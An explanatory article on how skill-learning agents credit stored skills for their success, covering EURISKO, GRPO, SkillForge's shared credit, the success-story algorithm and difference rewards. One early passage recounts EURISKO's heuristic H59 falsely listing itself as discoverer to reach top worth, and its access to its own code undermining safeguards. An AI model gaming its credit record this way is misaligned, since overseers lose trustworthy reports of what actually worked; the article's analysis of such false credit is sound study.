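# Counterfactual credit assignment for learned skills

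## Learners that reward their own skills

Counterfactual credit assignment for learned skills is a way to work out how much each skill contributed to a learning system's success. A skill is a reusable routine or written instruction that the learner stores and uses in later tasks. Its credit is the learner's score with the skill minus the score expected without it. The ideas come from older research on reinforcement learning and on teams of learners. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026, when several research groups trained language models that build and edit their own skill libraries. The underlying problem is much older, and Douglas Lenat encountered an extreme case of it at Stanford in the early 1980s.

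Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) was a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as set theory, chip design and a war game between futuristic fleets, and for new heuristics to search with. A heuristic was a rule of thumb, such as "if an operation has worked many times, try to generalise it". Each concept and heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1000, and when two applicable heuristics were otherwise tied, the program gave priority to the one with the higher worth. These values changed with results. In the war game, the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as ships carrying them kept losing simulated battles.

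One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers". This was hard to prevent because the program's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He settled on a small level of "protected code that the rest of the system could not modify". Lenat gave the episode one paragraph. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that the source code has since turned up in public Stanford archives, and seveno4's repository *EURISKO* gives instructions for running it. It is unclear whether anyone could reproduce H59 from those files.

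Protected code prevents false entries in the record, but a rule can still get credit for a good conjecture if it was active when the conjecture appeared and made no difference to it. EURISKO dealt better with a different useless rule, a looser version of heuristic H12 in which an OR had replaced an AND. The new version registered as potentially relevant much more often than H12 but proved truly relevant no more often, and EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO could compare that version with the original H12, but it had no such baseline for H59.

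Lenat also assigned credit himself. About every twelve hours of machine time, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the tournament win in the war game about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. It's hard to derive a 60/40 split from that, because removing either one would have lost the whole win. The same difficulty arises whenever an agent uses several skills at once.

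### The loop of a skill-learning agent

Current systems mostly store skills as short texts and give them to a language model. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for when it is finished, and an interface that lets other software call it. Written skills often specify less. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill only a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it, and the model has to work out the rest.

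Two test environments recur throughout this work. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent types commands to do household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it in the sink. WebShop is a simulated online store in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written specification.

An agent of this kind goes round the following loop:

1. It retrieves skills. In SkillRL the general skills always go into the model's context, together with up to six task-specific ones whose meaning lies close enough to the task description.
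2. It attempts the task. The model reads the task, the skills and the latest observation, writes an action, sees what happens, and carries on until the task ends or the steps run out. One complete attempt is a run.
3. It receives a score. In ALFWorld this is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. It, or another program, edits the skill library: adds a skill, revises one, deletes one or leaves things alone.
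5. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that actions from the better runs become more likely.

Designs differ most at the fourth step. In SkillRL, a separate, stronger model looks at failed runs in the task categories where the agent does badly and writes new skills to cover the gaps. *SkillMaster* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent edit the library itself. After each training run, the agent must propose a skill, update a skill or leave the library unchanged, and it has no delete action. On ALFWorld, proposals and updates fell from about 19% of these decisions early in training to about 2% at the end, while the library grew from 58 skills to 118.

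*SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deletes skills that perform poorly. Every ten training steps, it sorts skills by fitness, the share of runs with that skill in context that succeeded (the next section covers the problems with this measure). It deletes an active skill with a fitness below 0.4 once the skill has been used in 20 runs if it is a revised skill, or 50 if it is an original one. For skills in the middle range, a teacher model may write a revised variant based on up to eight recent failures. On ALFWorld, the library started with 44 skills, added 88 and retired 32.

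*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons to delete a skill. Its system permanently bans harmful skills, and it also removes skills that the model has absorbed and no longer needs to read. If the model later forgets an absorbed skill, new failures can lead the system to restore it.

SkillMaster's library, for example, included a written skill called Open Then Heat, with instructions to open the microwave, put the food inside and then heat it. In ALFWorld, unlike in a real kitchen, heating failed whenever the apple was inside the microwave and worked only while the agent held it. After discovering this by trial and error during a run, the agent revised the skill to Heat While Holding Target, whose principle is to keep holding the object while giving the heat command.

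### Rewards and baselines

The reward is the score at the end of a run. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. In these systems, the policy is a language model that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything in its context so far. Training changes the model's weights to increase the expected reward.

A run may contain dozens of actions and half a dozen skills, but it returns only one number. The credit assignment problem is to determine which of them contributed to that number. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, counts 56 core methods in reinforcement learning for language models alone.

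The simplest training rule makes every action in a run more likely in proportion to the run's reward. This works on average but it is very noisy. A success on a task that the policy nearly always solves pushes the weights as hard as a success on a task it has hardly ever solved, and a failure, with a reward of 0, pushes them nowhere. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline $b$, the score one would have expected anyway, and train on $R - b$. Provided $b$ does not depend on the action chosen, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update as it was, because the extra term vanishes:

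$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to action $a$, and these probabilities always sum to 1. A well-chosen baseline therefore removes noise without adding bias.

SkillRL, SkillForge and SkillMaster all build on one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gets its baseline by having the policy attempt the same task several times. For a group of $G$ runs with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of run $i$ is

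$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The three systems use groups of eight. Four are enough to see how it works:

| Run | Hard task: reward | Hard task: advantage | Easy task: reward | Easy task: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

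On the hard task the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the one success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73$. On the easy task the mean is 0.75 with the same standard deviation, so a success gets only a third as much. In both cases the rarer result gets the larger weight. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The algorithm then raises the probability of what the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. It limits how much any single update can gain from changing these probabilities, and it penalizes drifting far from the starting model.

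(Strictly, each run's own reward is part of the mean, so the baseline is not quite independent of the run. For the numerator this only changes the scale: $R_i$ minus the mean of the group equals $(G-1)/G$ times $R_i$ minus the mean of the other runs.)

GRPO does not measure what a skill is worth, even though it subtracts an expected score. In SkillRL, the agent retrieves its skills first and then makes all the runs of the group with those skills in context, so the baseline includes their average contribution and the subtraction removes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the two halves of the table were the same task, attempted without a certain skill on the left and with it on the right. The skill would have raised success from 25% to 75%, yet the advantages add up to zero on both sides, and nothing in the right-hand group alone shows that the skill did anything. The skill's effect is the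 difference between the two means, but ordinary GRPO training never produces the left-hand group.

### Using a skill and editing the library

A learner might want to credit the use of a skill in a run or an edit to the library.

In the microwave example, the run that led to the revision succeeded, and Open Then Heat was among the skills available to the agent. Going by the outcome alone, the learner would have credited the skill, even though its instruction had failed every time the agent followed it. The agent wrote the edit after the run was over, so the edit could only have helped in later tasks. When Yang and colleagues tried both versions on a related task, heating an apple and putting it in the fridge, the agent spent eight steps at the microwave with the old skill and two with the new one. They picked this single case as an illustration, but comparing later runs with and without an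 edit provides the right kind of evidence for its effect.

A bad edit also does longer-lasting harm than a single bad use of a skill, because the edit stays in the library and can spoil every run that retrieves it until it is removed. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which skills that models had written for themselves lowered agents' success by 1.3 percentage points, while curated skills raised it by 16.2 points on average.

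SkillMaster therefore rewards acting and editing separately. Acting earns the task's own score, and editing earns a score based on how related tasks go afterwards. GRPO ordinarily puts all rewards in a group on one scale, which would distort both scores because the task score is either 0 or 1 and the editing score varies continuously. Yang and colleagues instead compute separate advantages for acting and editing, and apply each only to the corresponding part of the model's output. Performance dropped on both ALFWorld and WebShop when they merged the two.

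A rising success rate is not enough to assign either kind of credit. Xia and colleagues list a success rate on ALFWorld of 14.8% for the untrained model and 77.6% after GRPO with no skill library. If a library had contained a useless skill during such training, that skill would have been present in more and more successful runs. *MASkills* (2026), which deals with teams of agents, has a language model read the record of a run and judge how each skill affected the outcome, compared with no agent having used it. This is the right comparison, but the result is a judgement and not a measurement. To measure the effect, the learner needs the score it would have got without the skill, on the same task and with the same policy and other skills.

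## How skills get credit for gains they did not cause

Finding out what score a learner would have got without a skill takes extra runs, and SkillForge avoids them. Ge and colleagues use shared credit: every skill that the agent retrieves for a run gets the whole score of that run. The program keeps two counters for each skill $i$, its uses $U_i$ and its successes $C_i$. After a run with score $R$ (1 or 0), it updates the counters of each retrieved skill and takes their ratio:

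$$U_i \leftarrow U_i + 1, \qquad C_i \leftarrow C_i + R, \qquad f_i = \frac{C_i}{U_i}$$

SkillForge uses the ratio $f_i$ as a skill's fitness to decide which skills to promote, rewrite and retire. A new skill starts on trial, with a placeholder fitness of 0.5 until it has five uses, and becomes active after ten. An active skill becomes stable once it has a fitness of at least 0.7 over at least 30 uses. A stable skill becomes active again if its fitness drops below 0.5. SkillForge rewrites or retires only active skills. When the library exceeds its cap (100 skills on ALFWorld), SkillForge removes the active skill with the lowest fitness.

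These rules can keep the wrong skill. In an invented example, the agent retrieves skill A only on easy tasks, which it completes 90% of the time with or without A. It retrieves skill B only on hard tasks, where B raises its success rate from 20% to 50%. After 100 runs with each skill, and ignoring luck, the results are:

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 90 | 50 |
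| Fitness under shared credit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Successes expected without the skill | 90 | 20 |
| True effect | 0 pp | +30 pp |

A becomes stable, but B does not. B's fitness is between 0.4 and 0.7, so the program may send it to the teacher model with a prompt to write a variant that fixes "the weakness shown by its moderate success rate". But B's success rate is moderate because its tasks are hard, and without B the success rate on those tasks would be 20%. If the library is full, the program may also remove B to make room, but it won't remove A. If B is itself a rewritten skill, SkillForge can retire it after 20 uses. There is a 13% chance that B will have seven or fewer successes by then and fall below 0.4 through bad luck alone.

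More generally, a skill's fitness is a sum of three things:

$$f_i = b_i + \Delta_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the success rate the agent would have had on the same runs without the skill, $\Delta_i$ is the skill's average effect on those runs, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. Only $\Delta_i$ should be credited to the skill. Ranking skills by $f_i$ gives the right order if $b_i$ is about the same for all skills and there are enough runs for the luck to average out.

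### Sources of false credit

The agent would often have succeeded without the skill. A successful run adds one success to the skill's counter whether or not the skill helped, so a skill with no effect ends up with a fitness of $b_i$ rather than zero. SkillForge reached a 92.4% success rate on ALFWorld, and at that rate a skill with no effect would easily become stable. At the end of training, 76 of the 100 skills in the ALFWorld library were stable. Many of them may well have deserved that status, but we can't tell which from their fitness.

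Easy tasks also distort credit by favouring the skills used on them. Ge and colleagues report that an agent trained with ordinary GRPO and no skill library succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks that involve putting one object somewhere and 64.7% of those that involve two. If these success rates stayed the same after adding a useless skill, the skill would get a fitness of 0.91 on one-object tasks and become stable, but a fitness of 0.65 on two-object tasks and become a candidate for rewriting. Such a split is quite likely because SkillForge retrieves skills by matching them to the type of task.

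Another skill in the same run may have caused the success. Suppose the agent always retrieves a useless skill C together with B. C then has the same counters as B, 50 successes in 100 uses, and more runs won't distinguish them. SkillForge retrieves six skills at a time, and skills written for the same type of task will often appear together. A harmful skill can survive in the same way if the skills retrieved with it are good enough. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that shared credit may slow learning where the agent cannot avoid retrieving certain skills together.

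The policy also improves while the counters are running. In SkillForge's ALFWorld training, the success rate rose from around 60% at step 50 to around 90% later. A useless skill with 40 runs at 60% success and another 40 at 90% has a fitness of 0.75. A useless skill that joined the library just in time for the later 40 runs has a fitness of 0.90, which is 0.15 higher only because the skill is newer. Ge and colleagues tried a moving average, which gives recent runs more weight. Average success over their three benchmarks (ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of questions to answer with a search tool) fell from 73.2% to 72.2%. A moving average reduces the effect of the early policy's failures, but it still credits the skill with whatever the policy has learned since.

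Finally, a skill can get credit by luck. If the agent completes 60% of a certain kind of task, a useless skill retrieved on 30 such tasks has an 18% chance of at least 21 successes, which is enough to make it stable. SkillForge checks again every ten training steps, so a skill that falls short gets more chances. A stable skill loses that status only if its fitness drops below 0.5, which may never happen at a true success rate of 60%.

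### Credit that feeds back into retrieval

False credit does more damage when it also influences which skills the agent retrieves next. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, describe a system that leaves the language model's weights fixed and changes only its skill library. Each skill $s$ has a utility $u(s)$, a moving average of the rewards on tasks for which the agent retrieved it:

$$u(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,u(s) + \alpha\,\bar r_s$$

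Here $\bar r_s$ is the skill's average reward in the latest batch and $\alpha$ sets how much that batch counts. This is shared credit again, since every retrieved skill gets the reward of the whole task. SELM then ranks the skills that fit the category of the task, together with general ones, by a mixture of relevance and utility:

$$\text{score}(s, x) = (1-w)\,\text{relevance}(s, x) + w\,u(s)$$

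Suppose $w$ is 0.3 and the context has room for one more skill. A useless skill has a relevance of 0.6 and a utility of 0.9, because the agent completes 90% of these tasks anyway. A new skill is more relevant, at 0.7, but has a utility of only 0.5. The useless skill scores 0.69 and the new skill scores 0.64, so the agent retrieves the useless one. The agent then succeeds at its usual rate, and the useless skill's utility stays at 0.9. The new skill might have raised the success rate to 98%, but the agent never retrieves it, so it gets no rewards and its utility stays at 0.5.

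The useless skill's utility doesn't grow without limit here because it is an average, not a running total. The skill stays in place because the system lacks data about its rival. EURISKO's H59 got credit for other rules' discoveries by writing its name into the records, whereas a skill in a system like this gets credit just by being in the context.

Before SELM adopts a changed library, it tests the library on a separate set of tasks and keeps the change only if the score is higher than the current library's. Both libraries are tested on the same tasks with the same model, so a difference in tasks or policy can't produce a false gain. But the test scores the library as a whole, so a useless skill can get in if it arrives in the same update as a useful one. SELM also retires skills with low utility and blocks their names from returning. This could happen to a skill like B, which helps on tasks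 that mostly fail.

### Comparing before and after

One can also judge a change by whether the learner has done better since making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into the success-story algorithm in the 1990s. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) describe it most fully in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. They note that Lenat's approach had needed occasional human judgement about which concepts were interesting. Their learner changes its own policy as it runs and judges those changes by reward alone. In a later summary, *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (2011) writes that the agent is always ready to undo an earlier change if "the reward per time since then has not increased".

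Before each change, the learner saves the parts of the policy that it is about to overwrite. From time to time it stops to check which changes to keep. Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to the present time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$ be the times that mark the start of changes still in force. The check enforces

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

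The average reward since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the surviving change before it. If the latest change fails this test, the learner restores the policy it had before that change and tests the next most recent change.

For example, suppose a learner made one change at time 100 and another at time 200, and had collected 10 units of reward by time 100, 30 by time 200 and 60 by time 300. At time 300, its average reward per unit of time is 0.20 since the beginning, 0.25 since the earlier change and 0.30 since the later one, so the learner keeps both changes. If the total at time 300 had been only 45, the average would have been 0.15 since the later change and 0.175 since the earlier one. The learner would then have undone the later change but kept the earlier one, because 0.175 is above the overall average of 0.15.

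The success-story algorithm has advantages over counting successes. An early change gets credit for later successes that it made possible, time spent learning counts against a change, and the learner can still undo a change much later. Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm in a maze where the agent had to write short programs to reach a growing set of goals. After each solution, the agent became more likely to use the instructions that had worked. After reaching the fifth goal, however, it favoured that goal's solution so strongly that it was slow to find the sixth, until the algorithm undid some of the changes. When the agent carried its learning over from one set of goals to the next, the algorithm cut the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. It kept 63 changes, compared with 996 in the version that never undid any.

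However, a trend in reward over time can make the test give the wrong result. In the example with 60 units of reward, both changes could have been useless. If the reward rate was rising anyway, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 per unit of time, the learner would have collected the same totals and kept both changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge the opposite case, in which reward keeps falling whatever the learner does and no change can pass the test. They also point out that the learner has only one sample for judging each change, the reward per unit of time since it was made. The learner has no measurement of the reward it would have collected over the same period without the change.

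Skill libraries that grow during reinforcement learning are particularly prone to this problem. Training is meant to improve the policy, so performance will usually be better after an edit to the library than before it, even if the edit is useless.

### Holding the policy still

Freezing the policy and changing only the skills can separate the library's effect from the policy's. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this at the end of training in *SKILL-V*. Their system attaches a checklist of observable behaviour to a skill, such as collecting two different objects when the task asks for two. The checklist may be too loose if a run passes it but fails the task, or too strict if a run fails it but completes the task. A language model then proposes a revision, and the system accepts it only if the new checklist predicts the outcomes of stored runs at least as well as the old one. On ALFWorld,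 ten revisions passed this test and the system's other checks. In a separate training run without this test, the system accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure of prediction worse.

Ma and colleagues are explicit that the outcome of a whole run does not establish that a particular skill caused it. They use the mismatches to choose which skills to revise and don't treat them as credit. To find out how much the library as a whole contributed, they gave the same frozen policy three different sets of skills on ALFWorld:

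| Skills available to the frozen policy | Success rate | Difference from no skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.59% | – |
| Initial library | 88.99% | +10.40 pp |
| Evolved library | 95.30% | +16.71 pp |

The evolved library therefore added 6.31 points over the initial one. Comparing complete training runs gives a much larger figure. Ma and colleagues also trained an agent with a library that never changed, and it reached 73.4%. Subtracting this from 95.3% would credit the library's evolution with 21.9 points. If the unchanging library was the initial one, the other 15.6 points are the difference between two policies using the same skills. Some of this difference may still be an indirect effect of evolution, since better skills can lead to better training runs, and some may be chance variation between runs.

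The frozen comparison has limits. The policy had trained with skills in its context, so it may have come to rely on them, and removing them could make it look worse than a policy that never had any. The 78.59% is close to the 77.6% for GRPO with no library, so perhaps this effect was small. The comparison is also between whole libraries, and any number of the roughly 200 entries in the evolved one could have contributed nothing. Ma and colleagues give no error bars for the comparison. Their ALFWorld validation batches had 64 tasks, and on one batch 6.31 points would be four tasks.

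### Evidence in favour of shared credit

Shared credit may measure a skill's effect poorly and still be good enough to manage a library. SkillForge, which uses shared credit to select skills, averaged 73.2% over the three benchmarks. Ge and colleagues compared it with SkillRL, which SkillForge builds on. They gave SkillRL the same number of rewritten skills from the same teacher, but it kept them all instead of selecting by fitness, and it averaged 70.5%.

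They also tested the credit rule directly, in two ways. One was a stress test in which the agent retrieved a single skill per run, so no other skill could share the score. In the other, the agent still retrieved six skills, but every decision about promoting, rewriting or retiring a skill used leave-one-out credit instead of fitness. Leave-one-out credit is the fall in score when one skill is removed and the others stay.

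| Credit rule | Skills per run | Average success | Rank correlation with shared credit | Same retirement decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 6 | 73.2% | – | – |
| Shared credit, single skill | 1 | 72.4% | 0.86 | 89% |
| Leave-one-out credit | 6 | 73.1% | 0.91 | 93% |

Leave-one-out credit was no better than shared credit on average. It scored 0.3 points higher on ALFWorld, 0.5 lower on WebShop and 0.1 higher on the search questions. The two rules led to the same retirement decision for 269 skills and different decisions for 21. The disputed skills were mostly close to the retirement threshold, with an average fitness distance of 0.07 from it, compared with 0.31 for the others. They also had fewer uses, 23 compared with 48. Ge and colleagues then changed only these 21 decisions in the original SkillForge run to match leave-one-out credit, without retraining, and average success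 rose by 0.1 points. They concluded that shared credit does not materially affect how the library develops.

The correlation of 0.91 is the best available evidence that the problem with A and B may not matter much in practice. If skills like A and B were common, leave-one-out credit would rank many of them in the opposite order, and such a high correlation would be surprising.

The correlation's value as evidence depends on a step that Ge and colleagues don't explain. SkillForge retires skills below 0.4 and makes them stable at 0.7, but leave-one-out credit is a difference between two success rates. Unconverted, it would be 0 for A and 0.30 for B, and the program would eventually retire both. Ge and colleagues must therefore have converted the values somehow. If they stretched and shifted all the values by the same amount, the ranking stayed the same and the correlation is informative. If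 they added back each skill's usual success rate, that step would have produced much of the correlation by itself.

The single-skill test is weaker evidence. Ge and colleagues warn that it changes how much advice the agent gets as well as how credit is assigned, so the drop to 72.4% does not measure errors in credit alone. Retrieving one skill at a time also removes only one source of false credit, the work of other skills in the same run. Task difficulty would still affect fitness, so A would still have a fitness of 0.90 and B of 0.50.

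Turning off retirement and the size cap altogether lowered average success by only 1.4 points, so 21 borderline decisions were never likely to make a visible difference. On ALFWorld, success was 92.4% at the usual retirement threshold of 0.4, and it stayed between 91.0% and 91.8% when Ge and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The agent can evidently do well with quite different decisions about which skills to retire, so its final score is a poor test of whether the right skills got the credit.

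Noise is also a problem, because Ge and colleagues trained each version only once and took their error margins from repeated tests of the same trained agent. Leaving out the initial filter, which typically removes three skills at most before training starts, lowered average success by 2.1 points. This may be because the filter also cleans up the examples used for the first round of fine-tuning, or two training runs may differ by that much anyway. If runs do vary that much, a difference of 0.1 between complete training runs means very little.

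Shared credit does seem able to catch skills bad enough to ruin a run. One rewritten ALFWorld skill had the agent pick up the target object before going to any furniture, which fails when the agent has to find the lamp first. Its fitness fell to 0.24, and SkillForge retired it.

Ge and colleagues collected 318 retirements from several training runs, and in 57.2% of them the skill had earlier reached the stable state. On average, fitness peaked at 0.67 and was 0.28 lower at retirement. They call this delayed obsolescence, meaning that a skill that used to work gets in the way as the policy matures. Reaching the stable state doesn't prove that a skill ever helped, since A would reach it too. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the later fall, although a shift towards harder tasks might. A skill that becomes stable with 21 successes in 30 uses needs at least 13 more failures to lose that status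 and 23 to drop below 0.4, even with no successes in between, and the policy is generally improving during that time.

Two annotators read the retired skills and attributed 74.5% of the retirements to an overly rigid order of steps. Their initial agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they settled disagreements by discussion. They classed only 3.1% of the skills as redundant, meaning that the policy no longer needed them. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the retired skills had become misleading and few were merely unnecessary. But SkillForge retires skills that accompany failure, and a redundant skill mostly accompanies success, so it keeps a high fitness and stays in the library. The share of redundant skills among those retired is therefore a poor guide to how many redundant skills remained.

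## What it means for a skill to cause a gain

A skill causes a gain only if the agent would have done worse without it. For a skill $s$ and a task $x$, let $\pi$ be the policy and $L$ all the other skills in the library. The effect of the skill on the task is

$$\Delta(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \pi, L \text{ with } s] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, \pi, L \text{ without } s]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected score, the average over a very large number of runs. If each run scores 1 or 0, this is the success rate. Both terms use the same task, policy and other skills, so an easy task raises both, and its effect cancels in the difference.

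A skill's effect depends on the policy and the library as well as the skill's text. A skill that adds 30 points for an untrained model may add nothing once the model has learned to do the same thing unprompted, and removing a skill may change nothing if another skill contains the same advice. Ma and colleagues measured this kind of effect by freezing their policy and removing its skills, but they removed the whole library at once.

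A single run gives a score with the skill or without it, but not both. If the agent succeeds with the skill in its context, the learner observes a score of 1 but not what that run would have scored without the skill. The agent can retry the task without the skill, but this is a different run because the language model makes new random choices. With enough runs with and without the skill, the difference between the two average scores approaches $\Delta(s,x)$.

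Even exact success rates don't show which successes the skill caused. Suppose the agent completes a task 50% of the time without the skill and 60% with it. In every ten attempts, the skill may turn one failure into a success and cause no failures, or it may turn five failures into successes and cause four failures. The effect is +10 percentage points in both cases, and knowing that is enough to decide whether to use the skill on this task.

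A skill's average effect over different tasks can hide its effect on each kind of task, which is more useful to know. Suppose a skill has the agent search closed containers first. When the object is in a drawer, the skill raises success from 40% to 70%. When the object is on a table, the agent wastes steps on drawers, and success falls from 80% to 50%. With equal numbers of both tasks, the average effect is zero, the same as for a skill that does nothing. But deleting the skill would be a mistake, because the learner could restrict it to the drawer tasks and gain 30 points on them. The average also changes with the mix of tasks. If 80% of the objects were in drawers, the average effect would be +18 points with the same skill and policy.

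### Four meanings of "without"

The definition leaves open what takes the skill's place when it is absent. Consider Heat While Holding Target, the microwave skill from SkillMaster, and suppose that the agent completes 80% of heating tasks with it. The other success rates here are invented too:

| In place of the skill | Success rate | Effect of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 80 − 65 = +15 pp |
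| Its earlier version, Open Then Heat | 50% | 80 − 50 = +30 pp |
| Neutral text of equal length | 60% | 80 − 60 = +20 pp |
| The next skill in the retrieval ranking | 75% | 80 − 75 = +5 pp |

All four effects are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. Comparing the skill with its earlier version measures the value of the edit. Half of that 30-point gain comes from removing bad advice, since Open Then Heat was 15 points worse than no skill, and replacing it with a blank page would also have gained 15 points. Comparing the skill with neutral text separates the effect of its content from the side effects of a longer prompt, which lowered the result by 5 points in this example.

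The last row matters most for deletion. If SkillForge deletes one of the six skills it would have retrieved, the seventh-ranked skill can move up into the context. The learner would then lose 5 points, not 15. Plain removal gives the right answer only if no other skill would take the deleted skill's place.

A poorer text for the same slot, with a success rate of 70%, would have effects of +5, +20, +10 and −5 points, each 10 points lower than the effect of Heat While Holding Target. The choice of comparison therefore doesn't change which of the two texts is better, but it does change whether the poorer one appears worth keeping. The choice also matters when the learner ranks skills from different slots, because each slot has its own baseline.

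In practice, some of these comparisons may give nearly the same result. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *The Trace Is the State*, using a team of three language-model agents that worked in sequence on maths problems. On 150 problems, they replaced the first agent's message either with nothing or with a fixed placeholder that kept the agent's place in the conversation but added no content. They found no detectable difference in the team's score between the two replacements (p = 0.92). But a placeholder need not be as long as the message it replaces, so a page of irrelevant instructions could still lower the team's score.

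### Listed, retrieved, read and acted on

"With the skill" is also ambiguous. A skill is listed if it is in the library, and retrieved if the system puts it into the model's context for a run. Here, the model reads a skill if the text influences what the model writes. The agent acts on a skill if it carries out the skill's steps.

The size of the effect depends on whether we measure the effect of listing a skill, retrieving it, or acting on it. Suppose the system retrieves a skill on 20% of tasks and the skill adds 15 points on those tasks. Listing the skill then adds an average of 3 points across all tasks. If the agent acts on the skill in half of the runs that retrieve it, and the text makes no difference in the other half, the skill adds an average of 30 points in the runs where the agent acts on it.

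The learner can decide whether to list or retrieve a skill, but it can't directly make the agent act on one. It is safer to compare runs with and without retrieval, whatever the agent did with the text, than to compare runs in which the agent followed the skill with runs in which it didn't. The agent may follow the skill in tidy kitchens and abandon it when something goes wrong, which would make even a useless skill appear to help. Dividing the difference between runs with and without retrieval by the share of runs in which the agent acted on the skill (here 15 divided by 0.5) gives the effect of acting on it, provided that the skill has no effect otherwise. That assumption is often doubtful, because an unused skill can still distract the model, and a warning works by keeping the agent from doing something.

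Reading is the hardest of the four to observe. For messages between agents, Chen and colleagues measure what they call influence, which is how well one can predict the next agent's response from knowing which message it received. If influence is close to zero, the next agent is ignoring the message. One could test skills the same way, by swapping a skill's text and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. A skill can have high influence and no effect on the score, because the agent can act differently without performing better or worse.

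### Difference rewards in teams of learners

The idea of rewarding a difference comes from research on teams. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, considered systems such as communication networks, in which many learning agents each control a small part. A world utility $G$ rates the behaviour of the whole system. The designer has to give each agent a private utility such that $G$ rises when every agent pursues its own private utility. If the designer chooses these badly, the agents work at cross-purposes, as in the tragedy of the commons.

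Their wonderful life utility takes its name from the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like if he had never been born. Each agent gets the world utility minus the world utility with that agent's part set to some fixed value, such as zero. The more common name today is the difference reward:

$$D_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})$$

Here $z_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $z_{-i}$ are the actions of all the other agents, and $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. $D_i$ is the value of $G$ when agent $i$ takes action $z_i$ minus its value when $c_i$ replaces that action.

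Suppose that agent $i$ switches from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while the others keep their actions. The subtracted term $G(c_i, z_{-i})$ does not contain $i$'s choice, so it cancels:

$$D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i})$$

Any change by $i$ that raises $D_i$ therefore raises $G$ by the same amount. A reward is called factored if it ranks an agent's actions in the same order as $G$ for any fixed actions of the other agents.

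Shared credit is also factored, since it gives every agent $G$, but the difference reward is better because it is less noisy. Suppose 100 agents each choose +1 or −1, and $G$ is the sum. If the other 99 choose at random, their total has a standard deviation of about 10, which is about ten times the size of the agent's own contribution. With a default of 0, $D_i$ is exactly the agent's own choice.

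The difference reward has two practical drawbacks, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, set out to avoid. Calculating $G(c_i, z_{-i})$ usually takes an extra simulation for each agent, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Their method, COMA, trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's future reward $Q$ from the state of the world $w$ and everyone's actions. The credit for agent $i$ is

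$$A_i = Q(w, z_i, z_{-i}) - \sum_{z'} \pi_i(z' \mid h_i)\, Q(w, z', z_{-i})$$

where $h_i$ is what the agent has observed so far and $\pi_i(z' \mid h_i)$ is the probability that it would choose action $z'$. The sum is the average estimate over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take them. The other agents' actions stay fixed.

The COMA baseline is different from removing the agent. Say a soldier in a computer game attacks with probability 0.8 and retreats with probability 0.2, and the critic's estimates are 10 for attacking, 5 for retreating and 2 for doing nothing. The baseline is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

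| Action | Credit under COMA | Difference reward (default: do nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 − 9 = +1 | 10 − 2 = +8 |
| Retreat | 5 − 9 = −4 | 5 − 2 = +3 |

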